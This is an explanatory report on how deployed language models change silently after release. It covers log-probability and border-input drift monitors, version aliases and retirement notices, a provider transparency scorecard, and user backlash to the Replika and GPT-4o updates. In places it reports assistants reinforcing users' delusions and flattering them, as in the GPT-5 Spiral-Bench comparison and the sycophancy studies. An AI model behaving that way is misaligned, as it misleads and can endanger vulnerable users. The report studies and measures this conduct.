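Suppose a model begins its reply to a fixed prompt with "That" 40% of the time, and 42% of the time after an update. By the sample-size formula used earlier for flattery, an outsider who saw only the replies would need about 9,500 from each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An outsider who could see the log probability of "That" would detect it much more directly, as a change from −0.92 to −0.87.

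A single token is enough to detect retraining because retraining usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, and the model uses nearly all of them to calculate the probabilities for any token. The prompt therefore doesn't have to be about the subject of the retraining. Chauvin and colleagues mostly used the single letter "x". Their longest prompt, 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

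They couldn't simply check whether the figures were identical, because rounding and server load make log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed. They used a statistical test instead:

1. Send "x" to the model N times in each of two periods, requesting one token of output and its log probabilities.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
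3. Average each token's log probability separately for each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Shuffle the 2N replies into two random groups, repeat steps 3 and 4, and do this many times.

The result of step 4 is the test statistic

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

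where n is the number of different tokens seen, and the two terms are token i's average log probabilities in the first and second periods. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.60, −1.10 and −2.70 in the second. The differences are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, so S is about 0.17.

The shuffling shows whether an S of 0.17 is large for this model. If nothing has changed, the period a reply came from makes no difference, and random groups should often give an S at least as large. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

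### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They made some copies by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, and others by deleting weights or adding random noise to them. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs below are for sampling once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

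| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for overall accuracy are 0.864 to 0.958 for log probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Log probability tracking was also much better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions required one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required half. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes a model far less per step.

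### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider, so the same open model at two companies counts as two endpoints. The researchers had no way to confirm when a model had really changed, so they set a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They compared each run of 24 hourly readings with the next, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

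The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. That is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The rule makes this monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test. When S is 1.0, the tokens' probabilities have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, and a single step of fine-tuning would probably move them far less. The 37 changes are therefore best understood as large and abrupt, and the result for OpenAI doesn't rule out smaller ones. Without a fixed reference sample, the rule can also miss gradual drift.

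Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company hosting one can still change the copy it serves or the software around it, so these models may be less stable than people expect. Open-weight models accounted for so many of the changes partly because about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that host them. But those companies also had a higher rate of change, about 1.1 per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together. The lower rate is uncertain because it is based on only three changes.

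In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about suspected changes they had found earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed any particular change, so the evidence for all 37 is statistical. Because the threshold was 12 standard deviations, random fluctuation is unlikely to explain most of them.

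The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities. The researchers tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 for requests made through OpenRouter, though not for those made through its own API. At the same prices, this would raise the yearly cost of monitoring from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still very low.

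### Prompts on the edge between two answers

In February 2026, some of the same researchers published a method that needs only the text of the replies (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The method looks for "border inputs", prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

These prompts are sensitive because of how temperature works. Before it calculates probabilities, a model gives every token a score. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap d, the probability of choosing the first at temperature T is

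$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

With an exact tie, d is 0 and each token comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. If an update gives the first token a lead of 0.05, its probability at the ordinary temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 51.2%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. For most prompts, though, one token already leads by a wide margin. At low temperature the model always chooses that token before and after a small update, so those prompts don't help detect the update.

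Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding creates some. The usual fluctuations between requests can also change the outcome of a near-tie, as in the earlier Qwen experiment with Feynman's birthplace.

The researchers find border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that get different answers. After trying 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the 131 endpoints they searched, which came from 34 providers. Trying more prompts or allowing some reasoning first on the remaining endpoints raised the figure to 78%. The method doesn't work if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible.

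Border inputs are prompts to which the model may give either of two answers. Each check sends five of them three times each and compares the answers with 50 stored answers to each prompt. One prompt would not be enough, because if its two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time and could appear to have changed. With five such prompts, this will happen on all of them at once in only about one check in 1,000.

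On an enlarged set of altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only replies reached 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67. Log probability tracking was still slightly better where it was available. For models fine-tuned for a single step, the new method's AUC was 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the stored ones for at least four days and then clearly differed for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

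One of the eight changes matched a public announcement. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The match shows the method works on a live service and gets the date right. It is weaker evidence that the method detects subtle updates, since replacing the whole model is about as large a change as a provider can make. Two further changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324, may be connected to a similar redirection at Together AI six days earlier, but this is a guess because they occurred at other companies.

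### GPT-5 in August and October 2025

Monitoring of this kind detects changes in probabilities, but users care more about what the assistant now does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a change in behaviour that mattered a great deal, but dated it much less precisely.

Researchers studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used 14 opening messages, such as one from someone who had slept for two hours and believed that elevators were responding to his thoughts. The language model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. Graders scored harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing the delusion or flattering the user, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

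In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues ran these conversations through gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for the version of GPT-5 then used in ChatGPT. They compared the results with a mid-August run of Spiral-Bench, the public test they had based theirs on. GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed.

Two different teams ran the tests, so the reversal might come from differences in testing rather than a change in the model. But much of the set-up was the same. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes the August version, in which Kimi K2 also played the user for 20 turns and GPT-5 graded the replies. Kirgis and colleagues limited the comparison to the 14 opening messages that both runs shared and used grades from GPT-5.

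The best evidence against a difference in testing is that GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs. If Kimi K2 had become a less gullible user or the grader had become more lenient, GPT-4o's scores should have moved too. This control isn't perfect, because GPT-4o almost never behaved helpfully through the API in either run. A slightly different set-up might therefore have brought out helpful behaviour in GPT-5 without affecting GPT-4o.

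The sample was small, with one conversation for each opening message, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Two human graders also scored the October conversations, and by their average GPT-5 showed only about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The August conversations have no human grades.

In August, The Decoder reported GPT-5 at the top of Spiral-Bench, with a safety score of 87 out of 100. That is hard to reconcile with a model that did ten times as much harm as good. The most likely explanation is that the score belonged to the reasoning model, which OpenAI offers under the separate name gpt-5.

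A plausible cause is an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI announced on 3 October. The update was meant to help the model recognise and support people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated version with the one from 15 August. In difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models handled them badly, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. But they show a large improvement on nearly the same problem, between nearly the same dates.

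The website for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* presents the reversal as an example of behaviour that "changes silently", which is only partly true if the October update caused it. ChatGPT users could read about the update on the day it began to roll out, but OpenAI's API changelog for developers had no entry about gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October. The changelog does include updates to later aliases of this kind, in February and March 2026.

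### What an alarm can establish

An hourly monitor can show that a model's output has changed and date the change to within about a day. Neither of the methods by Chauvin and colleagues can identify the cause, because new weights, a compressed copy of the model, a different system prompt and new hardware can all set off the same alarm.

An alarm also doesn't show that the change matters to anyone. The statistic S weights every listed token equally, however rarely the model would choose it. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, its log probability moves by 0.69, while a rise from 40% to 42% moves it by only 0.05. Most users would never see the first change. In one of the 37 cases, on the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to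 text.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an assistant is unchanged. In August 2025, Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A monitor that sent 24 requests a day would have had about an 18% chance of encountering the fault on a given day, and one odd reading would hardly move a daily average. A monitor on Anthropic's API would also have missed the changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. A provider could recognise requests that consist of a single "x" and send them to an unchanged copy of the model, though it would risk embarrassment if anyone compared the results with those for other prompts.

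Results from an API may not apply to the consumer app. Kirgis and colleagues had people paste the same kind of conversation into ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, although OpenAI offered that API alias for testing the model that ChatGPT was using.

These monitors are most useful for triggering slower and more expensive tests. After an alarm, a deployer can check the provider's changelog for that date and, where the contract allows it, rerun its own regression suite. The deployer also needs to have run the suite before the change, because the old model may no longer be available by the time the alarm goes off, leaving saved answers as the only record of how it behaved.

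## Version names and changelogs at nine providers

Every request to a model through an API includes the model's name, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" or "deepseek-chat". When a monitor raises an alarm, the deployer needs to know whether that name still refers to the model they tested. Some names always refer to the same version and others can be reassigned to a different one, and deployers often can't tell which kind they are using from the name alone.

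### Fixed names and moving names

A snapshot name stays with one version, while the provider can point an alias at newer versions. For GPT-5, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is a snapshot and plain "gpt-5" is an alias. Developers who use an alias get both improvements and regressions without changing their code.

OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT. According to its API changelog, OpenAI moved the alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, with almost the same note each time. In these notes, OpenAI explains which ChatGPT users have the model and recommends a different one for finished products, but doesn't identify the new snapshot or describe how it differs from the old one. An older OpenAI list had a "Current Snapshot" field for each model, but for ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o the field contained only another alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest".

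In 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* told developers that aliases moved to new snapshots, typically within a week of release, and recommended dated names for finished products. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that names without dates became permanent with Claude 4.6. So "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to change. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer undated names still move to new snapshots.

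Despite this promise, Anthropic warns that it can still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software around the model, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. It says such a change is the most likely cause if customers notice an unexpected difference under a stable name.

Google's aliases for its Gemini models move automatically to each new stable version. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* included a table of the version each alias pointed to, but a deployer investigating an old problem also needs to know when the alias moved. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked for the dates when OpenAI's aliases had moved. Another user replied that OpenAI had moved "gpt-4o" about a month after a newer snapshot came out and had moved some audio aliases without announcing it, though this is only one user's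 account.

### Eleven models called deepseek-chat

The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while repeatedly replacing the model behind it. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months. The dates in DeepSeek's *Change Log* match that count, and the log also lists an eleventh model in April 2026.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | Days until the next |
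|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, without reasoning | Retirement of the name set for 24 July 2026 |

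A deployer who took ten days to test V3.1-Terminus would have finished after DeepSeek replaced it. DeepSeek gave each update a name and a date, so the changes weren't silent. But there is no mention in the log of a way to keep using the outgoing version, so developers could learn about each change but couldn't avoid it.

Most entries in DeepSeek's changelog report improvements. In December 2024, for example, DeepSeek listed a rise from 74.8% to 82.8% on a mathematics benchmark. It tends to mention problems when it fixes them. The entry for V3.1-Terminus lists reductions in stray characters and in the mixing of Chinese and English, two problems users had reported.

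Even a name with a version number can refer to different models over time. The name "deepseek-v4-flash" referred to a preview model in April 2026 and to a retrained one from 31 July. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash.

### One family name, several versions

People who use a chatbot usually see only the name of a model family. In October 2026, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that most paid plans had GPT-6 Sol and that the free and Go plans had GPT-6 Luna, but it didn't mention a snapshot of either.

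Two versions of a model can share a family name at the same time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the newly tuned version was available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Sol through the API was therefore testing a different version from the one subscribers saw under that name in ordinary chat.

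The model can even change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Someone who returned to an old discussion of the bakery plan would have got their next advice from a different model.

### How long an old version lasts

A snapshot is fixed only until the provider retires it. The table compares recent examples with the minimum notice that OpenAI promises and that Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations*.

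| Product | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI API, specialised and image models | 3 months | GPT-Image-2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI API, preview models | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
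| ChatGPT | None given in the release notes | GPT-4o: 29 January to 13 February 2026 |

OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Both look like generally available models, which should get six months, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice alongside their entries.

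Anthropic's 60 days' notice is short for a company that has to test a replacement and rewrite its prompts. But Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, typically about a year after release, so deployers can plan before the notice arrives. Cloud companies set their own retirement dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

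Retiring a model also limits research on drift. Saved answers cover only the questions the model was already asked, and comparing two versions on a new question requires running both. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

Providers also differ in what happens to a name after its model is retired. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working, after receiving a notice that listed only dated names. OpenAI's public table lists the alias and the snapshot together, so both will stop working. At Google, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, which is a nuisance, but somebody will notice it. A redirect like DeepSeek's keeps the product running on a model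 that the deployer may never have tested.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a comparison of what companies disclose about changes after release. They asked 29 questions about nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked four more questions about seven hosts, which serve models on their own cloud platforms: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

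One researcher did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore the providers. Where every provider got zero, they searched for counterexamples.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
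| Publishes a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes measured safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that developers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Describes behaviour changes in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot tested in a safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
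| Discloses the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the evaluated model is the one served | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall found that companies document launches and prices much more consistently than changes to models already in use. Nearly all of the nine providers have a changelog, but fewer than half document behaviour changes. The exact count is uncertain because the paper gives "four of nine" in the text and 3/9 in the code beside it, and its tables don't show which is right.

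The total scores are less informative than these counts, because a long notice period can earn three points and a changelog only one. OpenAI came first with 23 points out of 37, Meta came last with 8, and the average was 16.4. Cohere could earn only 35 points because questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, and its score of 22 is a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score means missing public evidence, not misconduct.

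One of the zeros is already partly out of date. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek announced that it had moved its app and website to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, which gave chatbot users the dated version name. Developers still had to request it as "deepseek-flash", a name that DeepSeek reassigns to newer versions, so they could know which version they were using but could not stay on it.

### From a safety report to the model being served

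A safety report helps a deployer only if it describes the model the deployer is using. Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show how hard this is to establish, even for a well-documented model. OpenAI's system card gives safety scores for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers request GPT-5 under names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. A deployer could reasonably guess that it was the one dated at launch but couldn't confirm it. OpenAI's usage policies also cover the whole service, so an auditor can't tell which edition of the rules applied to the model tested.

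Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it means those figures don't describe exactly what customers get.

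The score of zero for verification depends partly on a strict standard. The written criterion is whether an outsider can map the model in the API to a published evaluation using public information. By that wording, Anthropic could fairly claim a point for Opus 4.7. But Abraham and Bucknall also looked for a way to prove that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers match those evaluated. A model name in an API response can't prove this, because the provider writes the name.

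Replicate gives each deployment a stronger identifier, a content hash, which is a string of characters calculated from the contents of the files. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March, records its hash and finds the same hash in June. If Replicate reports hashes correctly, the packaged model is identical, so any change in its answers has another cause.

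Behaviour can change even when the hash matches, because the hash doesn't cover a system prompt that a deployer adds, a safety filter outside the package or a router that sends some requests to another model. The customer also has to trust that Replicate runs the package it names, since nobody outside can inspect the server. If Anthropic had identified its models by hash in 2025, the hash of a stored model would not have revealed that its router was sending requests to the wrong servers.

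The same weights can also behave differently at different hosts. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Running a model at lower numerical precision saves memory but can change its answers. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model, and the other six hosts do not.

### Limits on checking from outside

Some providers' contracts discourage outside tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine restrict benchmarking or have terms that could plausibly be used against it. Cohere's terms forbid using the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products. Together AI, one of the hosts, also prohibits benchmarking.

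The six shouldn't all count equally. A ban on building a rival doesn't obviously stop a university from measuring drift, and researchers regularly publish tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The risk is greater for a company that both competes with a provider and tests its models. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest and rules for when a change should trigger disclosure.

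Technical restrictions may matter more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't return log probabilities or let developers set the temperature. This rules out the cheap monitor that sends the letter "x" and reads the probabilities. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in its API version of 21 October 2026, and earlier versions already rejected unusual values for Claude 4.7 and later models. The monitor that uses prompts where a model is almost evenly split between two answers needs a very low temperature, so it can't work as designed on these models. Neither company says it imposed these restrictions to hinder outside monitors.

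### ChatGPT's release notes since May 2025

After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. Its model release notes from then to August 2026 contain about ten entries on changes to how its models or voice mode respond. All are dated, and nearly all describe the change at least in general terms.

The best entries are specific enough for a user to check. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Anyone with old and new replies could count these. In a January entry, OpenAI disclosed that it had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, so readers at least know which part of the system may have caused a change in behaviour. The February claim that replies would be "more measured and grounded in tone" is much harder to check.

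OpenAI has mostly neglected the promise about limitations. Only one of these entries, on a June 2025 voice update, has a section on them. In it, OpenAI warned that the update might slightly reduce audio quality and that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling adverts or background music. None of the updates to written replies had a similar section.

OpenAI may have known of no drawbacks to those updates, but some clearly involved a trade-off. On 3 March 2026, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats. For the person opening a bakery, the warning about the first year's losses might be the most useful part of the reply. OpenAI doesn't explain in the note how it separated useful warnings from unnecessary ones, or how often the new model dropped useful ones.

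Some changes appeared in the notes late. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at its Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake. The only entry about these changes is dated 4 February, when OpenAI restored Extended. Users who had chosen Extended therefore got less thinking time than before for 25 days. OpenAI was candid about the mistake in the entry, but those users needed the information in January.

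OpenAI also spreads its record of model changes across several pages. The model release notes omit the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI announced these elsewhere. ChatGPT's general release notes, on a separate page, list model changes alongside product changes such as sticker packs and new payment methods. Developers also have to read the API changelog.

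One entry in that changelog comes close to what a deployer needs. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a fault in how they processed images. It named the affected models, said the fault had degraded image understanding, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations and retry affected work. It didn't publish the size of the effect, which would have helped customers decide how urgently to recheck earlier results.

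### Notes that list what became worse

In *Model ChangeLists* (2024), one of the earlier studies of model updates that Abraham and Bucknall cite, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues proposed a change to release notes. The notes would list the kinds of input on which a model has improved or become worse, instead of giving only its average performance.

An average score can rise even when one kind of reply gets worse. Suppose 80% of a provider's test requests ask for formatted data and 20% ask for advice on business plans. An update raises the success rate on data from 94% to 98%, but the share of business replies that mention the main risk falls from 90% to 80%. The overall score still rises from 93.2% to 94.4%. If a note reports only this score, the bakery owner and anyone building a product for small businesses will see an improvement and miss the drop in risk warnings, which a changelist would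 show them.

Producing such a list would take a lot of testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the provider would need about 200 independent business prompts for each version, by the formula used earlier for flattery. Testing fifty categories this way would take 10,000 prompts per version, plus retests to rule out false alarms. The list would also miss any habit that nobody had thought to measure, such as talking about goblins.

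Publishing exactly which dangerous requests a new model refuses less often could help people who want to make them. That justifies leaving out some security details, but not a decline in the quality of business advice. A provider that scores each behaviour separately in its regression suite already has many of the numbers for a list of behaviour changes before it releases the update.

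## How users reacted to changes in Replika and ChatGPT

Developers can check a changelog, but most people learn that a chatbot has changed by talking to it, and some are upset by the change. Researchers have studied how users reacted to an update to the companion app Replika in February 2023 and one to ChatGPT in August 2025.

### The two updates

Replika's maker, Luka, marketed the app as an "AI companion that cares". According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), roughly half of its users treated the chatbot as a romantic partner. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay without warning. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, as Boles (2026) recounts in *Chatbot attachment issues*, but the update also affected adult subscribers in other countries. On Replika's Reddit forum, users wrote that their companions had been "lobotomized" and that they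 felt "sexually rejected".

OpenAI advertised GPT-5 before making it ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, when most users lost access to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how many users agreed with the protesters.

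OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers within 24 hours of removing it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after adding settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. It didn't say whether that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If it does, the share among users who could was higher.

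### Counting the reactions

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied both updates in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. They classified each post by sentiment and main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

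| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users on both forums described the change as the loss of a relationship, writing that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The figures in the last row apply only to posts that expressed such a loss. Mentions of mental health were much rarer among all posts. An earlier Harvard working paper, cited in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, found that these mentions rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts on the Replika forum.

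De Freitas told Boles that the study measured language and did not include clinical assessments. Someone who writes "I can't cope without it" may be exaggerating, and someone in real danger may not post at all. Reddit users are also self-selected and more likely than most to use these products heavily.

The share of negative posts can also rise without a forum's regular members changing their minds. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a month, of which 200 (20%) are negative. If an update attracts 200 more posts from angry people who had never posted before, 400 of 1,200 posts (33%) are now negative. That would be evidence that the update upset people, but not that a further 13% of ChatGPT's users had turned against it.

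A separate study makes it unlikely that the rise was just ordinary monthly variation. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts before and after many model releases. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Posts about OpenAI's models had already been growing more negative, but only by about half a percentage point a month. The two studies probably share some posts, so they aren't fully independent.

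The same comparison shows that users react well to some changes. Negative posts fell by 10.5 points after Anthropic released Claude 4, and GPT-5.1 restored some of the goodwill lost with GPT-5. Backlash can also have causes other than attachment to an older model. Negative posts rose by 16 points after DeepSeek released R1, largely because high demand caused errors and downtime.

### Whether a warning softened the blow

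Negative posts rose by 25 points on the Replika forum, where users had no warning, and by 13 on the ChatGPT forum, where OpenAI had advertised the launch. The two cases differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the warning. Luka removed part of the intimacy that Replika sold, whereas OpenAI replaced one general-purpose model with another. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying customers almost immediately, so most of the 30 days after the update came after the reversal.

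The publicity was also about the arrival of GPT-5, and at least some users didn't expect to lose GPT-4o. One user, who called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business", complained to OpenAI about losing it "without prior notice".

The retirement in February 2026 is a better example of advance notice, since OpenAI announced it about two weeks ahead. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the day of the retirement. The notice didn't prevent a protest, but the removal was permanent, the campaign had been running for six months, and an announcement gives people time to organise. The number of posts is also a poor measure of harm, because someone who used the two weeks to save old conversations and rewrite prompts may have benefited from the warning and still posted every day.

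Wu also had GPT-4o mini sort the posts by what users asked for. In 46% of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain major changes, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects. In 42%, they wanted to keep or regain access, and some posts contained both demands. Users asked for a fair transition, including reasonable notice, in about 12% of the posts, and for compensation or other redress in 1%. These percentages are rough because Wu has not yet checked how reliably the model sorted the demands.

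### What people notice without a notice

Notices would matter less if users could easily spot changes themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum, written between July and December 2025. Some users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic". Others tested for it, including one who was using ChatGPT to plan a startup and suggested weak business ideas on purpose. It supported them all. People also put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or asked it again with a different slant to see whether the answer reversed.

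These are sensible tests, and the startup founder's works much like a regression suite. But they show how an assistant behaves now, and users were less reliable at identifying when it had changed. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, although the notoriously flattering version had come out in April.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "sycophantic" and "flattery", so nearly everyone in the sample had already noticed something. The study therefore can't show how many people were flattered without realising it. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while about 10% were positive about it or related behaviour, often because the user had found comfort in it during a bad time.

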